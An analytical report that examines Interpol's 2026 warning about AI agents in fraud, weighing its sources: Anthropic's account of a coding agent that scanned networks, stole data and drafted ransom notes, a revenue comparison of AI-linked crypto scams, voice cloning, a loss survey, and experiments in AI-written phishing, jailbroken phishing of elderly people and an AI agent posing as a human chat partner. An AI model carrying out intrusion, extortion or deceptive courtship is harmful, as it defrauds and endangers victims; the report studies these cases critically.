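# Interpol's 2026 warning that AI agents could industrialize financial crime

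## Background: organised fraud, Interpol and AI agents up to 2024

In the second edition of its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment*, published on 16 March 2026, Interpol warned that AI agents can run a fraud scheme from start to finish. These agents are software systems that pursue a goal by planning and carrying out the steps themselves. Interpol estimated that AI-assisted fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as fraud without AI. It expected fraud to escalate significantly within three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming easier to obtain and newcomers to fraud need little money or skill.

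### What Interpol is and what it can do

Interpol connects the police forces of its 196 member countries. Its General Secretariat is headquartered in Lyon, and national police officials in each country run a National Central Bureau, which is the contact point for the other bureaus. A secure network links the bureaus and gives them access to Interpol's databases, which include names, fingerprints and records of stolen passports. According to Euronews' *What is Interpol?* (2018), the organisation cannot arrest or detain anyone and has to work through local police, who use their national powers.

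Interpol tells journalists on its *Media room* page that it does not collect crime statistics and does not always learn of arrests in member countries. The lack of statistics matters for the 2026 warning because any figure Interpol gives for worldwide fraud losses, or for the profits of fraud that uses AI, comes from someone else's measurements.

Its best-known instruments are the colour-coded Notices. A national bureau that wants help from abroad asks the General Secretariat to publish one. Lawyers and police officers there check that the request complies with Interpol's constitution, which forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. All member countries can then consult the Notice. A Red Notice asks police worldwide to find a wanted person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. It is not an arrest warrant, and each country decides what legal value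 to give it (Interpol, *Red Notices*). Also relevant to fraud cases are Blue Notices, which seek information about a person, Purple Notices, which share knowledge of criminal methods, and Silver Notices, which trace criminal assets. Interpol began testing the Silver Notice in January 2025 and announced on 1 December 2026 that its General Assembly had voted to make it permanent (Interpol, 2026).

A Diffusion makes the same kinds of request as a Notice, but the national bureau sends it directly to some or all of the other countries, according to Interpol's *About Notices* page. Police forces use both to ask one another for help, so a rising count of fraud-related Notices and Diffusions may mean more fraud, or more cooperation against the same amount of it.

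Interpol has a separate tool for stopping payments, the Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP). Police in one country use it to ask the authorities in another to block a payment before the recipient can move the money on. Interpol launched I-GRIP in 2022 and handled more than 1,000 requests through it in each year of 2024 and 2025.

One of the largest recoveries came from a business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier so that a company pays the wrong account. Interpol receives more reports of this type of fraud than any other. On 15 July 2024 a commodity firm in Singapore received an email, apparently from a supplier, asking it to send a pending payment to a new bank account in Timor Leste. The sender's address was spelled slightly differently from the real one. The firm paid USD 42.3 million on 19 July and discovered the fraud four days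 later, when the real supplier asked where its money was. Singapore's police requested help through I-GRIP, and within two days the authorities in Timor Leste had found and withheld USD 39 million. They also arrested seven suspects and recovered a further USD 2 million, according to Interpol's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024). The recovery succeeded because most of the money was still in one account several days after the transfer, and the thieves would probably have kept it if they had been able to move it faster.

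### One fraud, stage by stage

Romance baiting combines a fake courtship with a fake investment. According to Interpol (2024), the schemes began in Asia in 2019 and spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Interpol originally used the common name "pig butchering" but dropped it in December 2024 out of respect for the victims.

Organised fraud begins with finding suitable targets. Criminals trade in stolen personal data, and groups in Southern and West Africa use AI-driven advertising to reach wealthier people, mostly in North America and Europe. Fraudsters then contact their targets through dating apps, social networks or direct messages.

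Online fraud is often run from scam centres, sites where many people commit it as organised work. Recruiters lure workers there with fake job advertisements, and the operators hold them and force them to defraud strangers in other countries. The centres first clustered in Southeast Asia. Interpol has since recorded them in the Middle East and North Africa, Central America and West Africa, and by late 2025 it had counted trafficked workers of nearly 80 nationalities. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a publication of the UN's crime research institute, cites estimates from the UN human rights office that at least 300,000 people work in the industry and that it takes in about USD 64 billion a year, more than two-thirds of it in the Mekong region. It is less clear how many of these workers are captives. Lucente writes in one place that "many" are trafficked and in another treats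 all 300,000 as forced labour.

The worker then builds trust by playing an attentive friend or lover, usually from a script, without yet asking for anything. When the victim seems ready, the worker brings up investing, typically in cryptocurrency. The victim installs a trading app that the fraudsters control and sees it report growing, fictitious profits. In many investment frauds, the criminals pay back the first stake with a supposed gain, which costs them a little and removes most of the victim's doubts.

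The gang rarely has to build that app, because it can buy or rent one. The sale or rental of ready-made tools and services to other criminals is called fraud-as-a-service. Interpol describes marketplaces that offer fake trading platforms, password-stealing tools, chatbots for grooming victims, and money laundering. In one example it gives, networks in Eastern Europe sell password-stealing kits to groups that run scam centres in Southeast Asia, and those groups use networks in South Asia to launder the money.

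Survivors of the scam centres have told police that they were instructed to try sextortion on victims who refused to invest. Sextortion is blackmail with the threat of sending explicit images of the victim to family, friends or colleagues. The images may be real or made with AI, so even a victim who never sent a picture can be threatened. Interpol has found the same fallback in African centres, where it is now a regular part of the scheme.

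When a victim who believes in the profits makes the large payment, the fraudsters cut off access to the account and vanish. Interpol's member countries in the Pacific put average losses from romance baiting at up to USD 83,000. The victim may later lose more money to another fraudster posing as a law firm or a police officer who can retrieve it.

The last step is the cash-out, in which the criminals turn stolen funds into money they can spend. They move the funds through cryptocurrency or the accounts of "mules", who are often unemployed young people, or hand them to professional launderers. During Interpol's Operation First Light 2026, Thai police uncovered a scheme that swapped the proceeds of romance scams between several cryptocurrencies to make the money harder to trace. One 20-year-old suspect's digital wallet had handled more than USD 122.5 million in ten months, according to Interpol's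 *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*.

### Who decides the next step

Both generative AI and AI agents can be used in this fraud, but they differ in who makes the decisions. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. Suppose that in the third week of the courtship, the victim writes that her mother is in hospital and she has no time to talk. A scam-centre worker can paste her message into a generative tool and get back a tender reply in fluent Portuguese, perhaps with a picture of flowers. The worker then decides whether to send the reply and whether this is a good week to mention cryptocurrency.

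An AI agent would have a goal, such as getting a payment from this person, and access to the accounts and tools it needs. It would answer the message about the hospital, wait some days until the victim sounded more cheerful, then bring up the investment again and send her the link to the trading app. If she refused, it would also choose what to try next. The people behind it would set the goal and collect the money.

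Many real systems would fall in between. For example, a chatbot might keep up the small talk by itself and pass the victim to a human closer once she shows interest in investing. It chooses its own replies but doesn't decide which stage comes next. Which of the six stages still need a person matters more than whether theSystem is called an agent. The same question is useful for any report of a "fully automated" fraud, since a system may find and write to targets without help while people still arrange the mule accounts.

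### Three meanings of "industrial"

When the 2026 assessment came out, Interpol's Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza, said that "we are witnessing the industrialization of fraud" (Interpol, 2026). Urquiza attributed this to AI, cheap digital tools and closer collaboration among criminals. "Industrialization" can mean at least three things here, and proving one does not prove the others.

Industrialization can mean that specialists each do one part of a fraud, using tools bought from others. This does not require AI. Interpol describes a South American group that took over victims' phone lines to intercept their bank security codes and then ordered credit cards in their names. Recruiters chose the victims and impersonated them, a technician forged fingerprints with laser equipment, and shopkeepers turned the stolen credit into goods. Evidence for this kind of industrialization comes from marketplaces,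 price lists and the structure of gangs.

It can also mean volume. One operation in Zambia uncovered a scheme with 65,000 victims and losses of about USD 300 million, and Lucente uses "industrial-scale" mostly to describe the size of scams. Victim counts and total losses show volume, but it is hard to infer causes from them because volume can grow with more workers, cheaper messaging or better software.

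The remaining meaning of industrialization is that software replaces human workers, as the power loom replaced the handweaver. Generative AI makes a scam-centre worker faster and more fluent, whereas an agent could make the worker unnecessary. If that were happening on a large scale, scam centres should be earning as much with fewer people, or investigators should be finding cases in which no person had been running the conversation. In February 2026 the UN human rights office cited an estimate of at least 300,000 workers, which suggests that replacement had not gone far by then. This is weak evidence, though, because captive labour is cheap and the people who profit from it may be in no hurry to change. Lucente also finds no systematic, comparable evidence on how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them, and warns that striking individual cases are shaping policy instead.

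Interpol uses "industrialization" in more than one of these senses. In one passage of its 2026 assessment, it says AI, cryptocurrency and rented fraud tools have together made fraud an efficient global industry, which is mostly a point about division of labour. A few paragraphs later, it says AI is speeding up industrialization by letting fraudsters reach more people with more convincing approaches, which is a point about volume. The claim that agents can run whole schemes is about replacing workers, and it needs separate evidence.

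### The first edition, March 2024

Interpol published its first global assessment of financial fraud on 11 March 2024. Jürgen Stock, then Secretary General, launched it at a fraud summit that the British government organised in London. The full report was for law enforcement only, so the press release is the public account of it.

In that release Interpol said that AI, large language models (the systems behind text chatbots) and cryptocurrencies, combined with rented phishing and ransomware services, had led to more sophisticated and professional fraud campaigns. Criminals no longer needed advanced technical skills to run them, and the cost was relatively low. This is the division of labour described above, with AI as one more thing that a gang can buy. Stock said that, as AI and cryptocurrencies developed, the problem was "only going to get worse without urgent action", but he gave no figure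 or date.

The rest of the release focused on people, with a sub-heading about trafficking victims whom organised crime groups use to carry out romance baiting. Its key findings covered the most common types of fraud, the networks of co-offenders behind them and an urgent need for better data.

The release does not mention AI agents or any other system that acts on its own. The restricted report may have discussed them, but nothing Interpol made public in 2024 indicates that it did. Every use of AI described in the release is compatible with a person reading the output and deciding what to do with it.

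## August 2025 to January 2026: the private reports Interpol relied on

By March 2026 Interpol was warning publicly about AI agents, which its 2024 release had not mentioned. In its footnotes, the 2026 assessment cites reports that private organisations published between August 2025 and January 2026 as the sources for its main claims about AI and its figure for worldwide losses. The example of an agent at work comes from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The figure of 4.5 comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. A claim about voice cloning comes from Group-IB, a security company, and the loss total comes from a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit organisation, and the software company Feedzai.

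Interpol also used its own intelligence and data from member countries, so its analysts may know of cases not in the footnotes. Outsiders cannot inspect that material, but they can compare the private reports with what Interpol wrote.

### The example of an agent running a whole scheme

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic, the operation potentially affected at least 17 government, healthcare, emergency services and religious organisations within a month. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between USD 75,000 and USD 500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and gave victims two or three days to pay.

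Anthropic divides the operation into five phases. The agent first scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for weak points. It then helped the criminal enter networks and collect passwords, wrote malicious software that security programs would miss, and copied files, which it sorted by what they might be worth. In the last phase it used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note that quoted their budget and staff numbers.

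The human operator decided to commit extortion and gave the agent standing instructions with preferred methods and a way of ranking targets. Anthropic regards these instructions as guidance only and says the agent itself decided how best to enter a network, which data to take and how to word a demand to frighten its readers. The agent also drew up "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from one set of stolen files, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing people named in it. The operator probably chose among these options.

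It is hard to tell how often the operator stepped in. Anthropic describes the AI as both a consultant and an active operator, and says it gave "real-time assistance" during the break-ins, which suggests a person was at the keyboard. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, went further, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted by OODA Loop. The exchanges in the report are simulations that Anthropic wrote to illustrate the case, so readers cannot use them to count the operator's interventions.

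The five phases also end with the ransom note. Anthropic does not say who answered the victims, who would have collected the Bitcoin or how anyone would have laundered it, and it does not report that any victim paid. The case therefore provides no evidence that an agent handled the cash-out.

This report is the only example Interpol cites for its statement that AI agents "can autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes". Interpol then lists the steps of such a scheme: studying the victims, harvesting their credentials, entering their systems, selecting valuable data, calculating the best ransom and writing an alarming note. The Anthropic case involved the same steps in almost the same order. They describe a break-in followed by blackmail, and few of them would occur in romance baiting or a false invoice scam.

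Extortion and fraud are different crimes, including by Interpol's own definition in the same assessment, which describes fraud as seeking "financial gain through deceptive actions". Victims of fraud pay because they believe something false, whereas a hospital that pays to keep its patients' records off the internet knows what it is paying for. The Japan Times (2025) described the case that August as a data theft and extortion operation. The two crimes overlap in some cases. Interpol counts sextortion as a type of fraud, although it works by threat, and criminals can use stolen records for identity fraud. In one of Anthropic's simulated ransom notes, the criminal's threats include committing financial fraud if the victim refuses to pay.

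Breaking into networks and romance baiting require different abilities. An agent breaking into a network gets quick, clear feedback, since a password either works or fails. A romance-baiting scheme takes weeks of conversation with one person, and the fraudster can only guess how much that person trusts them. An agent that is good at break-ins may also be good at romance baiting, but the break-ins at the 17 organisations are not evidence of that.

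Interpol wrote that agents *can* do these things, and one well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower claim, that a single criminal with a commercially available agent could do the technical work of extorting many organisations at once, which Anthropic thinks would previously have taken a team. The evidence doesn't show how common such operations are, because Anthropic can see only the accounts on its own service, and its investigators found this one through ad hoc searching rather than a systematic count. The company also sells the model and benefits from showing that it catches abuse, but it was admitting that its own product had done the damage, which makes the basic facts easier to believe.

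Group-IB's *Weaponized AI*, a January 2026 white paper that Interpol also used as a source, was more cautious about autonomy. The company wrote that fully autonomous AI-driven malware was "not yet in the wild" and expected AI to amplify human attackers without replacing them. Its researchers reported that sellers on criminal forums were advertising a bulk-email service as an autonomous agent. Group-IB and Anthropic do not necessarily contradict each other, because malware that acts alone after its release is different from an agent working for an operator. But Interpol wrote that agents could run entire schemes "today", while Group-IB's chief executive, announcing the white paper, expected autonomous AI to carry out attacks "in the near future".

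### What the same report found in ordinary fraud

Anthropic's report also describes several cases of conventional fraud, which Interpol did not cite for its statement about agents. The case closest to romance baiting involves a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram with more than 10,000 monthly users. Its operators marketed it to people running romance scams. The chatbot gave them access to several AI models and could produce images for fake profiles. The operators advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. In one example, a user asks the chatbot to write a compliment for a potential victim. The accompanying channels were mostly in Chinese, and the targets lived in countries such as the United States, Japan and Korea.

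The bot writes messages for a user who makes the decisions, as the generative tool does for the scam-centre worker. It removes the clumsy grammar that used to warn victims, and the number of users shows there was demand for that. Anthropic does not know how many of those users stole anything, or how much they stole.

In another case, a member of a Russian-speaking criminal forum used Claude to analyse data stolen from people's computers. Claude categorized the websites these people visited and ranked their interests to build a behavioural profile of each potential victim. A Spanish-speaking criminal used the coding agent to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards, so the agent's role in the fraud was programming the shop. Anthropic also found a working service for synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details, but says little more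 about it.

The longest of these cases concerns North Korean workers who obtained remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. They used Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews and then do the work. About 80 per cent of their use was consistent with holding a job. Many of them apparently could not program or write a professional email without help, and in one simulated example a worker asks what a smiling emoticon means. This is clearly fraud, because the workers lied to their employers about who they were. The scheme also needed a person at every stage, even if only to attend meetings.

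Anthropic sums up its fraud cases as an "end-to-end fraud supply chain", meaning that criminals used AI at every stage of fraud, from choosing victims to making money from stolen cards. Different criminals ran the different stages with different tools, and in none of the cases did a single AI agent defraud someone from start to finish. Together, the cases are good evidence that criminals were buying specialised AI services from one another.

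### How Chainalysis arrived at 4.5

Interpol's statement that AI-assisted fraud is 4.5 times as profitable is based on a post that Chainalysis published on 13 January 2026, *Record $17 Billion Estimated Stolen in Crypto Scams and Fraud in 2025*. Chainalysis studies blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers, and works out which wallets belong to scams. Jacqueline Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, explained the comparison to the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging the next day (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026).

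Some scammers buy AI tools with cryptocurrency, which leaves a visible payment on the blockchain. Chainalysis looked for payments to Chinese vendors, many of them on Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and large language models. It then compared scams with such payments to those with no visible link to these vendors.

| Measure | Scams linked to an AI vendor | Scams with no visible link | Ratio |
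|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | USD 3.2 million | USD 719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | USD 4,838 | USD 518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

A few very large operations can raise an average much more than a median, which is the value for the scam in the middle of the ranking. The daily medians therefore indicate that the typical AI-linked scam was also much larger than the typical scam without a link to AI.

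All the money in the table is revenue, meaning cryptocurrency that the scams received. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* likewise reported the figure as 4.5 times more revenue. Interpol wrote "profitable", as Chainalysis had before it, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. Profit is what remains after a gang has paid for its workers, software, stolen data and money laundering, and Chainalysis did not measure those costs. For example, a gang that took in USD 3.2 million and spent USD 2.8 million would have about 4.5 times the revenue of one that took in USD 719,000 and spent USD 319,000, but both would make a profit of USD 400,000.

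The comparison is also limited to cryptocurrency, which many frauds don't involve. In GASA's survey, 11 per cent of people who had lost money to a scam had paid in cryptocurrency and 29 per cent by bank transfer. Interpol applied the ratio to AI-enabled financial fraud in general. It may hold for false invoices or card fraud, but nobody had measured it for those.

The total in the post's title is partly a projection. Chainalysis had traced at least USD 14 billion received by scams in 2025 and expected the figure to pass USD 17 billion as it identified more of their wallets. PYMNTS reports that the 2024 total had grown in this way from USD 9.9 billion to USD 12 billion. That is about the same proportional increase, so the projection is reasonable. But the projection also means that many scams active in 2025 were missing from the data when Chainalysis published its comparison, and these may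 differ from the ones it found first.

Chainalysis could not know whether the scams in the comparison group had used AI, although Interpol described them as fraud that AI had not enhanced. Burns Koven told the senators that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis cannot see the purchase. A gang that pays for a chatbot subscription by credit card is counted as having no link, and free tools leave no payment to trace. The ratio therefore compares scams with traceable payments to certain AI vendors against all other scams, including an unknown number that used AI. As far as Burns Koven describes it, those vendors sold generative AI, so the 4.5 ratio is not evidence about agents.

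### Do AI tools make gangs rich, or do rich gangs buy AI tools?

A difference in revenue between two groups of scams does not show that AI caused it. Large gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools, and their size could explain the higher revenue.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 scam operations, of which 16 are large and take in USD 4 million each, while 84 are small and take in USD 400,000 each. AI makes no difference to anyone's revenue. Eight of the large operations and two of the small ones buy AI tools from a vendor that investigators can trace. These ten buyers take in USD 32.8 million, an average of USD 3.28 million. The other 90 operations, eight large and 82 small, take in USD 64.8 million, an average of USD 720,000. The buyers' average revenue is about 4.6 times that of the others, even though the tools did not increase it.

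The real data show signs of something like this. Burns Koven also reported that scams using bought phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for stealing passwords, were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams. For scams that bought social media accounts in bulk, the figure was 238. These ratios are probably so large because organised gangs buy such things and the "regular" group contains a great many tiny scams. It is hard to believe that a batch of fake accounts multiplies a gang's income by 238. The AI result came from the same method, so it deserves similar caution.

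Group-IB's white paper similarly reports that developers of live face-swapping tools, which cost between USD 1,000 and USD 10,000, sell them mostly to large scam enterprises. Chainalysis's method of detecting the links may add to the effect, because a scam that makes many transactions has more chances to leave a visible payment to a vendor, while a small gang that buys one tool through an intermediary is easier to miss.

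There is still a good case that AI raises revenue. It lets one worker keep up more conversations and write in languages they do not speak, and a face-swapping tool can get a fraudster through a video call that a suspicious victim asks for. The AI-linked group had more daily transfers, which fits Burns Koven's suggestion that these tools help gangs handle more victims at once. Group-IB found another possible mechanism in June 2025, when it uncovered a scam call centre whose software transcribed calls live and suggested replies to the human caller. Gangs that keep paying for such tools presumably think they are worth the money.

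Some AI tools are also cheap enough for small gangs. DL News described an illicit marketplace where dozens of vendors sold AI software for scams, one of them offering face-changing services for USD 200 in cryptocurrency. The 4.5 figure could also be too low, because the comparison group of scams with no visible link includes hidden AI users. If AI does increase revenue, those users raised the group's average and made the gap look smaller than it was.

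So the true effect could be larger or smaller than 4.5, and no one can tell which from the published figures. A better test would compare gangs of similar size, or follow the same gang before and after it first paid an AI vendor. Blockchains record the time of every payment, so Chainalysis may already have the data. The result would still need careful interpretation, since a gang might buy AI tools just when it is expanding for other reasons.

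Chainalysis sells its tracing software and data to banks, businesses and government agencies, and the testimony recommended that they use such technology more. But Burns Koven was cautious about the mechanism, writing that the numbers "suggest" greater efficiency and possibly more victims, a trend she called "consistent with the industrialization of fraud". Two months later Interpol linked AI to industrialization in much the same terms, but without the qualifier "suggest".

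### A voice from ten seconds of audio

Interpol wrote that attackers need just ten seconds of someone's voice to make a highly convincing clone, which they can use to impersonate that person and get past authentication systems. Interpol's source is Group-IB's 20 January 2026 press release announcing the white paper. The release says that attackers take samples this short from social media, webinars and phone calls. The white paper repeats the claim but gives no test or reference for it.

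Group-IB's evidence about cloning comes mainly from watching criminals trade. Its researchers infiltrate forums and marketplaces, read the advertisements and assist in investigations. They found "synthetic identity kits" with cloned voices or AI-generated video actors from USD 5, and voice services for less than USD 10 a month. Advertisements are a good source on what is sold and at what price, but they can't show how well a clone works, and sellers have reason to exaggerate. Group-IB also took part in an experiment with the broadcaster Channel News Asia that cloned a journalist's voice on a public platform. The white paper doesn't give the length of the recording or the share of listeners who were fooled.

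Group-IB reports that new forum discussions with AI keywords in the title rose by 371 per cent between 2019 and 2025, but nearly all of that increase came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the number rose from about 4,600 to 24,000. It was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. The market for deepfakes that can defeat identity checks kept growing, but from a small base. Group-IB counted seven usernames posting about such services in 2022, 50 in 2024 and 53 in the first nine months of 2025.

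Listening tests offer better evidence on the voices themselves. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) summarises a *Scientific Reports* study of voice clones that commercial tools can make from a few seconds of audio. Listeners took the clone to be the real person about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised the AI-generated ones only about 60 per cent of the time. These results support Interpol's claim, and the recordings used to make the clones may be shorter than ten seconds.

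Clones did less well in a later test, *VIPBench* (2026), a set of voice comparisons released that November. People listened to a clone and a real recording of the same speaker, and in 41 per cent of responses they judged that the voices belonged to different people. A clone can sound human and still not sound like the person it copies. The tests used different recordings and tools, so the gap between their results does not mean that cloning got worse.

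Neither result directly measures how often a fraud would succeed. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, but she may hear it crying over a bad line while a caller says the girl has been kidnapped. Group-IB describes a call in which a mother heard what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter, and a man demanded USD 1 million and then USD 50,000. The police found the girl safe. A fraudster can also call many families and make money even if most of them notice something wrong.

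The claim about authentication systems has weaker support. Group-IB reports that it helped one financial institution detect 8,065 attempts to pass an identity check for loans with AI-generated photos. These attempts show that criminals use deepfakes against such checks, but not that a voice cloned from ten seconds of audio would get through.

Group-IB sells fraud protection and threat intelligence, and the white paper credits the company's product with a sharp fall in the number of new devices behind the attack on the loan checks. Group-IB also names Interpol as a partner, and the press release quotes Craig Jones, a former Interpol director of cybercrime, saying that "AI has industrialized cybercrime". This doesn't make the claim about voices false, but it means Group-IB was not an entirely independent source when Interpol cited it two months later.

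### How a survey became USD 442 billion

Interpol's figure for worldwide losses comes from the survey in GASA's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), not from police records. The research agency Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 countries and territories. Participants came from online panels and answered questions for about 15 minutes. Opinium used quotas and weighting to match each adult population by age, gender and region. GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), the announcement that Interpol's footnote links to, reports as its main results that 57 per cent of adults had experienced a scam in the previous 12 months and 23 per cent had lost money.

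GASA uses the United States to show how it estimated losses from survey answers. Of the 2,500 Americans in the sample, 558 (22.3 per cent) had lost money. Applying that share to 267 million American adults gives 59.6 million victims, and multiplying by their average loss of USD 1,086.70 gives USD 64.8 billion. The USD 442 billion total is the sum of such estimates for the 42 markets.

Each American in the sample therefore represents about 107,000 others, and one person who reports losing USD 10,000 adds more than USD 1 billion to the national total. A typing error or a joke answer could add as much. To guard against this, GASA removed at least the top 2 per cent of reported amounts, and up to 5 per cent in some countries. That makes the result more stable, but it probably also removes some real losses from romance baiting, whose victims can lose their life savings.

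Other features of the survey push the total up. Almost half of the participants had a university degree, and GASA found that highly educated people were more likely than average to lose money. In poorer countries, members of an online panel probably also have more money to lose than the average adult. The survey's estimates of scam losses in Nigeria and Kenya look doubtful for this reason. They are equivalent to around 11 per cent of the economy, compared with 0.2 per cent in the United States. GASA also counted losses that victims later recovered, and its definition of a scam includes goods that never arrived.

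Interpol wrote that the losses occurred "in 2025 alone". The American part of the survey ran from 26 February to 14 March 2025 and covered the previous 12 months, so most of the losses it recorded must date from 2024. GASA calls the losses "worldwide", but according to its notes on method the total covers only the 42 markets, so the worldwide figure would be higher.

Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a later study with the Stop Scams Alliance, reached a total similar to GASA's. It estimated that 15 million adults, or 6 per cent, had been victims, whereas GASA's sample implied 22 per cent. Gallup's total works out to about USD 4,500 per victim, four times GASA's average. The totals are similar because these two differences offset each other, so the match is only modest support for GASA's method. Both totals are far above the USD 16.6 billion in losses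 that the FBI's complaint centre recorded for 2024, as one would expect when many victims never report the crime.

The survey cannot show whether fraud is growing. GASA's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) estimated the worldwide loss at USD 1.03 trillion, based on 58,329 responses. The 2025 figure was less than half that, but GASA had stopped extrapolating to the whole world and had cleaned its data more strictly, and it advised caution in comparing the two years.

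Feedzai, which co-published the survey, sells fraud detection to banks, and GASA has corporate members in the same field. The report includes statements from several companies and public bodies, one of them by Nicholas Court, acting head of Interpol's financial crime centre. There is no sign that Court had any part in the survey itself.

The USD 442 billion figure includes scams that used AI and scams that did not, so it does not measure how much damage AI has done. It also covers only what individuals said they had lost, which excludes companies that pay false invoices, like the commodity firm in Singapore.

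## What experiments had shown about AI agents and scams by early 2026

Anthropic and the other companies Interpol cited had observed criminals at work, which made it hard to tell how much of a fraud AI could carry out on its own. Researchers have tested this since 2023 by building their own scam systems and trying them on volunteers, employees and simulated victims. By early 2026 they had shown that AI could find targets, approach them and win their trust with almost no human help. They had much less evidence on whether it could take a victim's money, and their experiments did not include the cash-out.

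### Finding targets and writing to them

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built to send phishing emails, which are deceptive messages designed to get the reader to click a link. The tool searched the web for a person, wrote a profile of their work and interests, and sent them a tailored email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 per cent of the targets, while for 4 per cent the tool had found the wrong person. The same job took the researchers about 34 minutes per target by hand, whereas the AI did it for about four cents. The targets were volunteers who had made the search easier by stating where they worked or studied and in what field.

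In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,700 people at a university, starting with only their email addresses. Their system read the first five search results for each address and found public information on 3,310 people. A personalised email cost about three cents. Gathering information about a target no longer needs a person, at least when the target has a professional life online. A retired farmer may not appear in any search, but criminals can buy stolen data about him instead.

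It is harder to say how well the emails work. The 2024 trial split 101 volunteers into four groups of about 25. An ordinary spam email got 12 per cent of its recipients to click. The AI's emails and an email by human experts each got 54 per cent, and AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited got 56 per cent. With groups this small, the true rates for the AI and the experts could easily be 20 points apart. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The AI therefore matched a good mass email, which is easier than matching an email an expert has written for one reader.

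Czybik and colleagues compared phishing emails personalised by AI with ones personalised by people, as part of a university's security training. Generic emails got 3.9 per cent of recipients to click, emails personalised by AI 10.0 per cent, and emails personalised by people 24.2 per cent. The researchers regard the AI result as a lower bound because they used only freely available models on their own computers and made little effort to optimise the attack.

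The difference between the 54 and 10 per cent click rates gives a rough idea of how well volunteers represent real targets. The volunteers in the 2024 trial were recruited around universities and had agreed to receive marketing emails in return for a USD 5 gift card or donation, so an invitation to join a research project was plausible and welcome. The people in the later study were going about their work. The two studies also used different models and emails, so recruitment cannot explain the whole difference, but a click rate among volunteers does not reliably predict what a criminal would achieve. Comparisons within one trial are more reliable, and in both trials the AI's tailored emails did much better than generic ones.

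Volunteers can also be more cautious than real targets. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older people from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. All the participants knew they were in a study on emails, and some received several within a few days, which may have made them more suspicious.

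Emails by earlier models needed more editing by people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a test with 112 participants, emails by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44 per cent, against up to 79 per cent for emails that people had designed with psychological techniques. Only a quarter of the 2023 AI emails were usable as written, and the rest needed changes to be credible or relevant. A year later, Heiding and colleagues judged that 71 per cent of their AI emails needed no changes. Mass emails were easier for AI to write even in the earlier period. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested about 9,000 employees of a large American university and found that AI-written emails were as effective as those by communications professionals.

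### Weeks of conversation

Romance baiting takes weeks of chat, far longer than getting someone to click a link. The best evidence on those weeks of chat comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which combined an experiment with interviews. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers spoke to 145 insiders from scam centres in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

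The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13 per cent took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. The percentages describe only this division, but insiders from other centres also said that low-level staff chatted with victims and senior staff collected the money.

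From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in this period reported using a commercial chatbot daily. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history, then copied the results into the conversation themselves. Fewer than 35 per cent described trials of greater automation, such as one worker using AI to keep up several chats at once. Nobody reported software that ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for the messages.

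The experiment tested whether AI could do a scammer's job. For seven days, 22 participants texted with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. It remembered earlier conversations, imitated human texting habits and restarted the chat after a long silence. Both partners followed a week-long plan that the researchers had adapted from scammers' manuals, so the agent chose its words and some of its timing but not the stages of the scheme. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

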